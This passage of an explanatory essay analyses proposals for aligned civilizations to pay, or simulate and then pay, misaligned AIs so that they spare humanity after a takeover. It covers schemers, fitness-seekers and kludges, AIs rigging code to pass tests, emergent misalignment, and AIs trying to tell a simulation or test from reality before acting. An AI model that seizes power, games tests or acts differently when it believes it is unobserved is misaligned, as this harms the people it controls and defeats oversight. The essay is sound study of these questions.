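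The gas analogy also exaggerates the problem, because it counts differences in every molecule. The payers only need to predict something like the gas's pressure, which can be predicted very well without locating a single molecule. Suppose their simulated histories diverge from the real ones by 1,000 bits, but paperclip maximizers win in 1% of both. Paperclip maximizers then get their full share, even though the payers are wrong about who built them and how. Grouping histories by what the AI wants can't increase the divergence and may greatly reduce it.

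Nobody knows how much AIs' values depend on the details of their training. If most training methods push AIs towards a few kinds of goals, a rough simulation could get the proportion of AIs with each kind about right. If an AI's goals depend on small accidents during training, such as the order in which it saw its data, the payers would need a far more detailed simulation.

The payers can group AIs in this way only if AIs that want the same thing also behave alike. Suppose a paperclip maximizer could tell that the payers' simulations never include a history like its own. It could then take the Earth without reducing the number of paperclips anyone makes, because the payers would judge paperclip maximizers by the ones they had simulated. But it may have no way to tell, which is partly why Soares later withdrew his argument.

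### How many bits the payers can afford

The table uses the measures and the cost from the worked example and varies only what the payers spend. The last column gives the loss at which an AI breaks even.

| Share of their universes that the payers spend | Payment ÷ cost with a perfect sample | Largest affordable loss |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 1.01 | 0.01 bits |
| One hundred-thousandth | 10.1 | 3.3 bits |
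| One ten-thousandth | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| One hundredth | 10,100 | 13.3 bits |
| Everything | 1,010,000 | 19.9 bits |

Giving ten times as much offsets a loss of only another 3.3 bits. If every type lost 50 bits, the payers could give up their entire universes and still provide only about a billionth of what the trade requires. So at these figures, the trade would fail if Soares's lower guess is right.

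But most of the cost in this example comes from a year's delay, which sparing the humans might not cause. Matolcsi suggests that a sensible AI would want to think for a while before launching probes that it might lose control of, and could meanwhile build its factories somewhere like Mars. If sparing the humans costs the AI only one star, payers who spend a ten-thousandth of their universes can lose about 55 bits before the trade stops being worthwhile for the AI. With a loss of 50 bits, the AI would still get about 34 times what it gave up. With a loss of 1,000 bits, the trade would fail even without the cost of the delay.

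The payers can use any spare bits to hedge. A civilization with a hundred rival theories about what misaligned AIs want could give each theory a hundredth of its budget. If one theory is exactly right, every type gets at least a hundredth of its proper share, a loss of at most 6.6 bits. At 101 times the cost, the payers can just afford that loss.

Mistakes can also cancel between civilizations, because pᵢ is an average over all the payers. Suppose there are ten equally common types of AI and ten equally rich civilizations. Each civilization wrongly believes that only one type exists, and each picks a different one. Together they still pay each type its correct share. avturchin's argument about other people's mistakes works only if mistakes cancel in this way.

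Errors that all the payers share don't cancel out. For instance, all of them live in branches where alignment succeeded. If that experience makes them underestimate how often AIs end up with some strange goal, they will all underpay the AIs that have it.

### How wide the pool should be

The payers also have to decide which branches to sample from. Matolcsi has suggested that the first deals could be between the winners of the AI race, both human groups and misaligned AIs, in branches that split on or after the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. This date could serve as a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for people to expect each other to make it without talking. The winners could then extend their deals to branches that split earlier, and eventually to universes with a different past. He expects these later deals to be harder because the next boundary is less obvious and the wants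 of more alien minds are harder to guess.

If the branches split recently, the mismatch should be small. The branches share all their history before the split, so the payers have good records of the companies, people and research that produced the AIs they are trying to predict.

However, few of these branches may contain a payer. Soares describes a tradeoff that depends on when the branches split. If they split very late, the survivors are almost the same people as the victims and have the strongest reason to help them, but hardly any survivors exist. If the branches split much earlier, there are more survivors, but they have far more doomed populations to look after and may prefer the ones most like themselves. They also have more trouble telling which of those populations really existed.

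Soares guessed that saving a doomed Earth, starting from 2024, would take more than 75 quantum coincidences, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. He expected much better odds if the branches had split 50 years earlier, since quantum events can affect who is conceived.

Greenblatt replied with an estimate based on Soares's life. He supposed that Soares is 35 and that the risk of a takeover would be one part in ten billion higher if Soares had never existed. Soares's existence depended on perhaps one bit of quantum luck 35 years ago, so one bit that far back can change the risk by at least one part in ten billion, which is vastly more than one part in 2⁷⁵. For a split ten years ago, Greenblatt supposed that ten bits of luck could give Soares an extra week of work, perhaps by sparing him an illness. That would change the risk by about one part in ten trillion.

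He admitted that the argument was messy because it averages over facts that are the same in every branch. Earth could be doomed by a very wide margin in some of the cases he averaged over and near the line between doom and survival in others. Soares similarly said that he works on AI risk for the sake of the cases in which his choices can affect the outcome.

Greenblatt's number is a lower limit, and he agreed that trade would be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived. If sparing the humans costs one hundred-millionth of a universe, surviving branches that rare could cover just a hundredth of the cost, even if they sampled perfectly and spent everything they had.

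A wider pool is better if it raises the ratio of survivors to failures by more bits than it adds to the mismatch. Suppose the payers spend a ten-thousandth of their universes and the cost is still one hundred-millionth. In a narrow pool where one civilization in a million survives and each type loses 1 bit to mismatch, the payment covers about a two-hundredth of the cost. In a wide pool where 1% survive and each type loses 5 bits, the payment is about three times the cost.

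The AIs also have to guess which pool the payers chose. An AI that doesn't expect to be in any payer's pool has no reason to spare its humans, so the payers may want to use an obvious boundary even if another would give slightly better odds.

### Paying only the AIs that the payers can identify

The payers don't have to cover every AI in the pool. Suppose they know the right proportions for a share s of the misaligned AIs and know nothing about the rest. They can spend their whole budget on the AIs they know, so that pᵢ = qᵢ / s for those types and zero for all the others. The known types accept when

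h × f > s × m × c.

If s is 10%, the payment in the worked example rises from 101 to about 1,010 times the cost, and the humans survive in a tenth of the branches where AIs took over. The payers could instead cut their budget by 90% and still offer 101 times the cost.

D is infinite in this case because some AIs get nothing at all. But the trade can still save people when D is large. If 99% of AIs get about the right payment and the other 1% lose 1,000 bits, D is about 10 bits, which is more than the payers in the worked example can afford on average, but 99% of the AIs still accept. The number of Earths saved depends on how many AIs individually get enough, which may not be clear from D.

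Concentrating the budget also helps payers who can't afford to pay every AI. If their budget covers only a tenth of the total cost, they can pay up to a tenth of the AIs in full. They would choose the ones they understand best.

AIs that know they are outside the chosen group have no reason to cooperate, and their humans die. But an AI that has just taken over may not know whether distant payers understand AIs like it. If it thinks the chance that they do is s, it has a chance s of getting 1/s times the usual payment. Its expected payment is the same as if the payers covered every AI, so an AI with linear values would spare its humans whenever h × f is greater than m × c.

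A short list of likely goals is useful only if many misaligned AIs have those goals. If ten goals account for a third of all misaligned AIs, payers who predict those ten correctly can save a third of the worlds. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally common types of misaligned AI, a list of a trillion covers only about one AI in 10¹⁸.

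## Working out what a particular AI wants

A civilization that has sampled a particular AI still has to find out what that AI wants. If it has simulated a history up to the moment of takeover, it has the AI's code and a full record of its training. It can then reason from the training, watch what the AI chooses, examine the AI's internals, or ask the AI.

### Reasoning from the training

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring what they do and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Someone who knows the scoring rules can ask which motives would have led to high scores. The behavioral selection model, a framework for predicting AI motivations, is based on this idea. In this model, a motive is likely to drive the finished AI if the actions it leads to during training cause training to preserve it.

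*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the framework's author, describes three kinds of AI that would do well in training. A fitness-seeker wants to keep its influence after training, or something closely tied to that, such as a high score. A schemer has a long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and aims for high scores because surviving training will give it more power later. A kludge has a mix of narrower desires that happened to score well, such as to flatter users or to rig code to pass a particular test.

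The fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge would all act the same way during training, cheating whenever cheating scored better. But a payer could offer the fitness-seeker a high score, would have to discover the schemer's goal, and might find nothing that the kludge wants in large amounts. The payer could detect a wrong guess only when the AI got options it never had in training. A takeover provides such options, so a civilization that can simulate a takeover has a chance to catch its mistake.

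Training can also affect an AI in ways that are hard to guess from the training content. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

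When the training data included a request for the same flawed code, for example for use in a class, the model didn't become malicious in this way. The form of the training data matters too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably produce the effect, while artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did.

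So a payer would need a good theory of training as well as a list of what went into it. Such a theory may be possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity inside models as they read test questions before further training, and could use it to predict how aligned the models' answers would be afterward. A civilization with enough computing power could also rerun the training to get the AI itself, but it would still have to work out what the AI wants.

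### Why behaviour doesn't settle what an AI wants

Suppose an AI runs a factory and can make either a paperclip or a staple each minute, and it always makes a paperclip. At least four explanations fit this behavior equally well, the most obvious being that the AI wants paperclips.

| What the AI wants | How it chooses | Value to it of a paperclip made elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | It takes the best action for its goal | Positive |
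| As few paperclips as possible | It takes the worst action for its goal | Negative |
| Nothing | It makes paperclips whatever its goal is | None |
| To choose "paperclip" itself, every time | It takes the best action for its goal | None |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They were studying how a machine could learn what humans want from what humans do. In their model, an agent has a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer who sees the behaviour π knows only that

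p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because there is always a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the result assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone who has a program for p and R can get the behaviour by running p on R, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a few lines to that program gives either of the last two explanations in the table, so both are close to the shortest possible. The explanation with the reversed goal is about as short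 as the correct one, because adding two minus signs takes very little code.

These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol, but they would have to know that explanation first.

### What an informed payer could add

People often agree about what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. An observer can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

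A superintelligent payer could start by assuming that the AI is competent, which rules out the second and third explanations in the table. This assumption is safer for an AI that has outmanoeuvred humanity than for a human. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for chocolate and wine. But the payer shouldn't assume that the AI is perfect. If the AI wastes a little metal on every paperclip because of an accident of training, an observer who assumed perfection would wrongly conclude that it wants to waste metal.

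The payer could also assume that the AI cares about outcomes in the world, not only about its own actions. This assumption rules out the last explanation, and the payer can test it by reading the AI's code. Code can reveal a difference that behavior doesn't, since two programs can behave identically while one counts the paperclips in the world and the other follows a fixed rule. The proof doesn't cover this kind of evidence.

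The payer might not need to know the AI's true goal. A civilization that wants to save humans only has to know whether the AI would spare them if it expected paperclips in return. It doesn't have to know whether paperclips are good for the AI, as it would if it wanted to do the AI a favour. Whether the AI would spare the humans is a fact about its behaviour, so every explanation that fits all of its behaviour makes the same prediction.

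The payer hasn't seen all of the AI's behaviour, though. If it has watched the AI only in the factory, the four explanations could lead to different predictions about how the AI would respond to an offer from another branch. To find out which prediction is right, the payer would have to present the AI with something like the real offer, and the AI might act differently if it suspected a test.

### Choices that current models make

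The most detailed attempt to infer an AI's values from its choices is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

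matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its possible results. An AI has to do this to accept a quantum lottery that it regards as a gamble, although it is much easier to do with a 50% chance of $100 than with one chance in 2¹⁰⁰.

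With this method, an error shows up as a ranking that changes when it shouldn't. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The outcomes included preventing a death in each of seven world regions. While writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above six of these, compared with two while writing a video script and none in the other three settings.

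A payer also needs to know how much of one thing the AI would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged over the models. For the pair at the 90th percentile, it was about 22 times the lowest. In the worked example from the earlier sections, the payment would still be worth more than four times the cost even with a 22-fold error.

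A more serious problem would be values that don't extend to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar's *Incoherent Values?* (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and added six variations on each, three worse and three better. A model should choose an improved version of an outcome over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses the original. GPT-5.4 kept all seven versions in order in 41.3% of comparisons, and in 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small reversal among the seven counts as a failure. Still, a bargain depends on the AI preferring ten planets to one, and these models often failed to rank more of a good thing above less of it.

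Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came closer to testing a payment. They first worked out what seven models preferred, and predicted choices left out of the analysis with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry was the best. Other models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

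Models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly than for outcomes they ranked low. The work for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since their work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to try hard. They also did worse work for harmful causes, so they weren't ignoring the outcomes altogether.

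This seems to me the most discouraging result for a payer, because a ranking of outcomes is no use if the AI won't act to get the ones it ranks highest. The result may only mean that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or that they treat writing tasks as instructions to follow. An AI that takes over a world must be acting on some motive, but the payer can't assume that a list of preferences will reveal it.

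### Looking inside the AI and asking it

A payer with the AI's code can also look for the motive directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear probes to predict the utility of each outcome from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to the choices themselves, so their internal activity must carry information about how they rank outcomes.

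A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. It might detect what the model expects people to approve of, which would match the model's choices only while it had people to please. The payer can check by changing the internal quantity the probe measures and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Vetter and colleagues did this with features linked to sarcasm, deception and similar traits. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal.

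Asking an AI what it wants takes the least effort of any method, but it is also the easiest method for the AI to abuse. It can fail even when the AI isn't trying to deceive. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference if asked.

An AI's reasons to lie depend on who is asking. Before a takeover, an AI with unwanted goals has a strong reason to hide them from its developers. An AI that hopes for a payment wants the payer to know whether to make paperclips or obelisks, but it gains by exaggerating how much it needs. A payer could therefore trust the AI more about the kind of payment than about the price, and check both claims against the code.

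*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* describes inverse constitution learning, a way to combine these methods. Some developers write a constitution, a document of principles that they want a model to follow. Inverse constitution learning would use a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to reconstruct the principles it actually follows. If the three kinds of evidence point to different principles, the payer knows that it has misread at least one of them.

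### A few kinds of goal or a great many

Working out what a particular AI wants is easier if misaligned AIs want only a few kinds of thing. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

Research on emergent misalignment offers another reason to expect clustering. Language models learn to imitate many characters from human writing, and extra training may strengthen one of them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's models that predicts whether a model will become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that harmful training on four unrelated subjects involves a small shared set of internal directions, which exist before that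 training. Blocking these directions during training prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to a model without that training produced it. According to a summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues also found that different harmful datasets push models in nearly the same internal direction.

Other papers suggest that emergent misalignment is less orderly. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, so its responses become erratic. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied. The models' internal activity swung back and forth during training whether they were becoming more or less aligned, and some of the apparent misalignment may come from quirks of the datasets and tests.

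Even if harmful training always brings out the same character, that character may not have a goal. Betley and colleagues describe their models' behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed". If such an AI did form a goal, it might want to dominate or hurt people, and it would then give up much more than a planet by sparing them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs' goals to be alien and hard to predict. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives curiosity as an example. Any capable AI will look for useful information, but any number of strange drives could lead it to do so, and it needn't enjoy murder mysteries as people do, because training finds different shortcuts than evolution does. If developers trained an AI to keep promises, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to end up with a preference as far from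 promise-keeping as a taste for ice cream is from having children.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi takes more familiar goals seriously, considering AIs that care only about their survival, their reward signal, or some huge but limited task. Fitness-seekers would belong to the same group. The persona research suggests that AIs could have distorted human values.

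These views conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that an AI's goals will be far from human ones, but a payer's task depends on how much AIs' goals differ from each other. If training always produced the same alien goal, a civilization that had learned that goal from one simulation could pay every such AI. An AI with a familiar goal can also be hard to pay. One that cares only about its own survival gains nothing from a distant planet, however well the payer understands its goal.

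### From language models to an AI that rules a world

Experiments on current models provide little evidence about how common each goal is among AIs that take over. The models' values may converge because they learned from much the same text, so their convergence doesn't show what AIs would want in branches that split off two hundred years ago, though it is better evidence about a narrow set of recent branches.

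AIs that take over are also unrepresentative of AIs in general. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of advanced AIs are kludges, 9% are fitness-seekers and 1% are schemers, and that their chances of taking over are 0.1%, 10% and 50%. Then about 6% of the AIs that take over are kludges, 60% are fitness-seekers and 34% are schemers. A payer that relied on a survey of ordinary AIs would expect almost no schemers, though schemers would rule about a third of the branches where AIs take over. Since a schemer's goal could be almost anything, this selection might make the goals of ruling AIs more varied than those of AIs in general.

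*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that the model also leaves out what happens when an AI thinks about its own motives, which might be the main influence on them. The paper also predicts that AIs will influence each other's motives once they have better memory and communication, much as culture shapes what people want.

### Values before and after reflection

An AI may want one thing when it takes over and another after it has thought for a thousand years or built a successor. An AI whose wants are a kludge seems especially likely to change what it wants, because it has to settle conflicts between those wants and could do so in many ways.

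An AI with a clear goal has a reason to keep it, since a successor with different goals wouldn't pursue it. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this attitude by asking models to rank futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models disliked the bigger reversals more. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that current models resist such changes in practice.

Yudkowsky and Soares think of a young AI and its smarter successor as different people. Few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four, and a superintelligence might not feel bound by its younger self's promise to spare humans. They are discussing deals with people in the same world as the AI, but someone offering a deal from another branch faces the same difficulty.

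The payment has to appeal to whichever version of the AI decides what happens to the humans. In Matolcsi's version of the proposal, the AI must rewrite itself so that it will never harm them, before it becomes much more intelligent. If the rewrite holds, the successor cannot choose to harm them, so the payer only has to satisfy the young AI. That may still depend on the AI's later values, because the young AI may want whatever it would want after long reflection. If reflection will lead it to value obelisks, a planet of paperclips would not satisfy it.

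If the AI can't bind its successor, the successor can kill the humans at any time, so the payer has to satisfy both AIs. In the worked example, the payer could spend half its budget on each set of values, and each half would be worth about 50 times what is lost by sparing the humans. The successor's share could be smaller, because most of that loss comes from the delay at takeover, and the successor gives up only a planet.

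It matters why the payer is unsure about the later values. Suppose reflection could lead to any of 16 goals. If chance determines which one, so that each arises in a sixteenth of the branches, the number of goals cancels out, just as the number of value types does. But if reflection always leads to the same goal and the payer can't tell which, 15/16 of the successor's half is wasted. What remains is worth about three times the cost.

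A payer can probably predict the young AI much better than its successor. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a promise can bind an AI if the other side understands the AI's mind well enough to tell whether it will keep the promise after it matures. They think humans can't do this but two superintelligences might. Even a superintelligent payer would struggle to predict a successor that thinks with the resources of a whole galaxy, because the payer can devote only a small part of its own resources to the attempt. But the young AI runs on human-built computers, so a payer would have enough computing power to run it many times.

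## Paying a simulated AI instead of predicting a distant one

A payer that can run a young AI many times could also make it a direct offer, the main proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The aligned civilization builds a simulated world, lets an AI take it over, and pays that AI if it spares the humans there. An AI in the real world gets nothing, but it spares its humans too, because it can't tell which kind of world it is in.

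### How the scheme works

The civilization simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI, and in some of them a misaligned AI takes over. At that point the AI is smart enough to defeat humanity but hasn't yet built anything much smarter than itself. Matolcsi thinks a civilization with the resources of many galaxies could fool it. The simulators control everything the AI perceives, and the AI can't know what kinds of computer exist outside its world, or even whether physics is the same there.

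The simulators then watch what the AI does. It has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It also has to rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real. Matolcsi acknowledges that changing its own goals reliably may be hard for an AI, so he lets it take as long as it needs.

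If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans, or starts testing whether its world is real before it has made the change, they stop it, and the most it can then expect is a server to run on.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer thinks it has a probability s of being in a simulation. Sparing the humans gains it ten planets if it is in one and costs it one planet if it isn't, so it should spare them when

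10 × s > 1 − s,

which means when s is above 1/11, or about 9%. Testing first is no better than refusing. An AI in a simulation would lose the ten planets by testing, while an AI in the real world would save only the one.

The AI also has to believe that the simulators will pay. Some commenters pointed out that nobody alive today can bind people in the far future to do so. Another replied that a young AI wouldn't know whether those people would pay either, and would put the chance at about a half. The AI would then need s to be above 1/6.

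After the rewrite, the AI is free to expand into space. The further it gets, the less plausible it is that anyone would simulate so much for its benefit. It may eventually conclude that its world is real and that nobody will pay it, but by then it can no longer harm the humans.

Under this scheme, the payer has to guess much less. It can watch whether the AI spares the humans, and it can give the AI planets without knowing what the AI will make from them. Matolcsi says Soares's objection that the payer can't know what each AI wants "doesn't even type-check" here.

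Paying a simulated AI could also influence AIs that follow causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act that will cause the best results. Such an AI has no reason to spare anyone to earn payment from another branch, because nothing it does can affect what the payer there predicts. But if it might be in a simulation, sparing the humans might cause the simulators to pay it. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over could well reason this way.

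### A paperclip maximizer and a corkscrew maximizer

Matolcsi gives an example with no multiverse. The universe contains just two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. Their code, histories and worlds differ. Aliens in another galaxy are simulating one of them, and the other is in the real world. God tells both AIs that they are the only two, and that one of them is in a simulation. The simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives up a simulated one, while the real AI will get nothing in return for giving up a planet.

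Neither AI knows which it is. If each thinks the chances are even, an AI that gives up a planet gains five planets and loses half a planet on average, so Matolcsi expects both to give one up. The aliens have then got an AI they never modelled to give up a planet, without knowing what that AI wanted.

They can do this only because the real AI is ignorant too. If God added that the aliens simulate only paperclip maximizers, the corkscrew maximizer would know that it was real and would keep its planet. So the payers don't need to know what the real AIs want, as long as the real AIs don't know which AIs the payers simulate.

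One commenter considered the offer unfair and compared it to tossing a coin, looking at the result, and then asking someone to bet on heads. The comparison would hold if the payers could limit their offer to AIs that will lose by it, but they deal directly only with the AIs they have to pay. Still, the real AI in the example does lose a planet, and nobody anywhere makes anything it wants in return.

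### The chance of being in a simulation

Soares replied that God's announcement is misleading because it suggests that the two possibilities are similarly likely. A real AI gets no such announcement and has to estimate the odds from what it sees.

Let p be the probability that the AI is in an ordinary branch, with a history that runs back to the Big Bang. Soares put the probability that it is in a simulation at about

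p × 2⁻ᴺ,

where N is the entropy of the distribution from which the simulators choose their worlds. They have about 2ᴺ worlds to choose from, so the chance that they chose this one is about one in 2ᴺ.

If N is 10, the AI should think it is about a thousand times less likely to be in a simulation than in reality, so an offer of ten planets is worth about a hundredth of a planet to it. The simulators could make up for this by running more simulations, but to match the loss of one planet, they would have to give away about 10¹⁵ planets if N is 50 and about 10³⁰ if N is 100.

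Matolcsi answered that Soares had applied the penalty to only one of the two possibilities. The AI knows no more than the simulators do about which worlds the Big Bang produced, so as far as it can tell, the chance that a real branch would contain exactly the world it sees is also about one in 2ᴺ. The two penalties cancel, and the AI is left with the same odds of being in a simulation as before it looked around.

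He illustrated this with another example. Suppose evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches, and each successful civilization runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI that knows only this should think it has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and that one of its makers is called Sam Altman. Some of these facts might be very unlikely in real branches, but the AI has no way to know that, so its estimate should stay at 2/3.

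The commenter dxu defended Soares using the example of a Solomonoff inductor, an idealized reasoner that considers every computer program that could produce its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. One such program computes the whole quantum multiverse and picks out a branch. A program that puts the observer in a simulation has to do the same and then find the simulation within the branch, so it must be longer.

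Matolcsi thought the two programs would be about equally long. Each has to specify a branch, a planet (Earth or the one with the server) and the AI's location on Earth or in the simulation. Soares agreed that this would be right if the simulators could run only one world. Since they could run any of 2ᴺ worlds, the program for the simulated AI needs another N bits to specify which one they ran.

A real AI can't compute the multiverse to check whether its world follows from the Big Bang. Soares thought it would assume so anyway, because no other explanation of what it sees is nearly as simple. An AI that refused to assume this would have to take seriously the idea that it was a random accident with false memories, and he doubted such an AI could kill anyone. But he called this step a "too-clever-by-half inelegant hack", and said nobody yet has a theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe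 should reason about such things.

### What Soares conceded

By this point neither was persuading the other, and Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. Soares accepted. While they worked out the terms in private, Matolcsi convinced him of two points, and Soares conceded before any judge ruled.

The first was that simulators can use the AIs of real species nearby as their samples. Such an AI has a real history, so the simulators' distribution needn't have much more entropy than the true one. Soares accepted that there could be such species within reach, and that this was enough for the argument.

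The second point applies even if the simulators' distribution matches reality poorly. The AIs should still accept the offers, as long as they can't predict how the values of simulated AIs differ from those of real ones. If they all accept, AIs control more of the multiverse, and each can expect to gain.

The second concession does more to help a payer that can't identify the AIs it needs to influence. In the earlier example of a disk with curves drawn on it, only one type in 1,024 really existed, and payers who couldn't see the curves wasted nearly all their money on the rest. If an AI can't see the curves either, it doesn't know whether its own type is one of the thousand that exist in nature or one of the million that may exist only in simulations. It should then accept whenever the payers spend more in total than the real AIs give up, which is the condition h × f > m × c again, without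 any loss from mismatch. A real AI might still belong to a type that nobody pays, but it can't know this when it decides.

Soares still thought the scheme was a roundabout version of a simpler trade. Suppose the simulators hide from a real AI nearby, and pay it two stars if it gives one to the species that made it. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the species from the AI for one star, and give the species another. Everyone would end up with the same number of stars as under the original scheme.

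If human survival depends on a sale to local aliens, Soares expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant, since the buyers might want humans for reasons of their own. Even kind buyers might not be acting to keep a bargain, since people who say they would rescue an alien species from its AI don't usually require that the species would have done the same for them. Soares does concede that a non-negligible share of buyers would act out of obligation.

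Matolcsi would also simulate worlds that don't start from any real species. A misaligned AI might explore everything within its reach, find no friendly aliens, and so know that nobody was coming to buy its humans. If civilizations also simulate worlds from scratch, that AI would still have to consider that it might be in one of them.

### Whether an AI could tell

A commenter then argued that Soares had conceded too much. If most of the worlds that the simulators consider plausible exist nowhere in nature, a perfect reasoner should be able to notice that most simulations are unrealistic. It would expect to see an unrealistic world if it were in a simulation, so when it sees a realistic one, it should conclude that it is probably in the real world. In the extreme case, where its world exists in one real branch and no simulator has run it, the reasoner could be certain that it was real. The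 commenter was unsure how far this applied to an AI with limited computing power.

Soares agreed that the problem was real. He thought even a superintelligence would find it hard to convince another superintelligence in a simulation that it might be living early in the real universe's history. Simulators could interfere with the AI's internal checks, but this would make trading with it harder and come close to threatening it. If the AI can tell it is in a simulation, simulators can buy far less. Soares thought this hardly mattered, because the simulators could still use real species.

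These objections are weaker when the AI is young. It is still running on human-built computers when it has to decide, and the simulators have had millions of years to prepare. They only have to keep it unsure whether it is in a simulation until it has rewritten itself. An AI that could become much more intelligent without breaking the rules would be harder to deal with.

An AI might also infer from the simulators' ethics that it is in the real world. Matolcsi wants every being in a simulation to end up glad that it exists, so he would prefer to fill the simulated worlds with actors or unconscious imitations of people, if the AI couldn't tell the difference. He can't make the AI itself unconscious, because if no simulator ever created a conscious AI, every conscious AI would know that it was in the real world. He also refuses to create an AI that would be miserable for its whole existence,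 so an AI that is constantly miserable could infer that nobody is simulating it and that it can safely kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this risk because he thinks such AIs are unlikely and would rather keep to his principle.

He also suggests several ways to make simulation seem more likely or the reward more attractive:

- Some simulated civilizations could be less prepared than real ones. An AI with incompetent makers would then suspect that more competent civilizations exist and might be simulating it.
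- The simulated universes could be small, so that AIs would suspect the simulators of having far more resources than they can see.
- The simulators could tamper with an AI's reasoning to make it underestimate how often civilizations succeed at alignment. A real AI that reached a low estimate then couldn't trust it.

Matolcsi isn't sure the tampering would be ethical. Greenblatt doubts the small universes would work as intended on a sophisticated AI, since a payer still has to offer more to influence AIs in places with more measure.

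### When the number of simulations matters

Soares and Greenblatt agree that the number of simulations makes no difference for one important class of AIs, those that want as many paperclips as possible across the whole multiverse. Soares imagines that humanity survives in one branch in a billion, and that each surviving civilization runs a trillion simulations. An AI that counted copies of itself would think it was a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than not. But all the payments have to come from the billionth of the multiverse where humanity survives, so they can't be worth more to the AI than that billionth, however many simulations there are.

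The algebra gives the same result. Suppose each aligned civilization runs r simulations and pays an amount b to each AI that spares its humans. An AI that counts copies by measure puts the chance that it is in a simulation at

(h × r) / (h × r + m).

If it has linear values, it compares b multiplied by this chance with c multiplied by the chance that it is in the real world. It should spare the humans when

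h × r × b > m × c.

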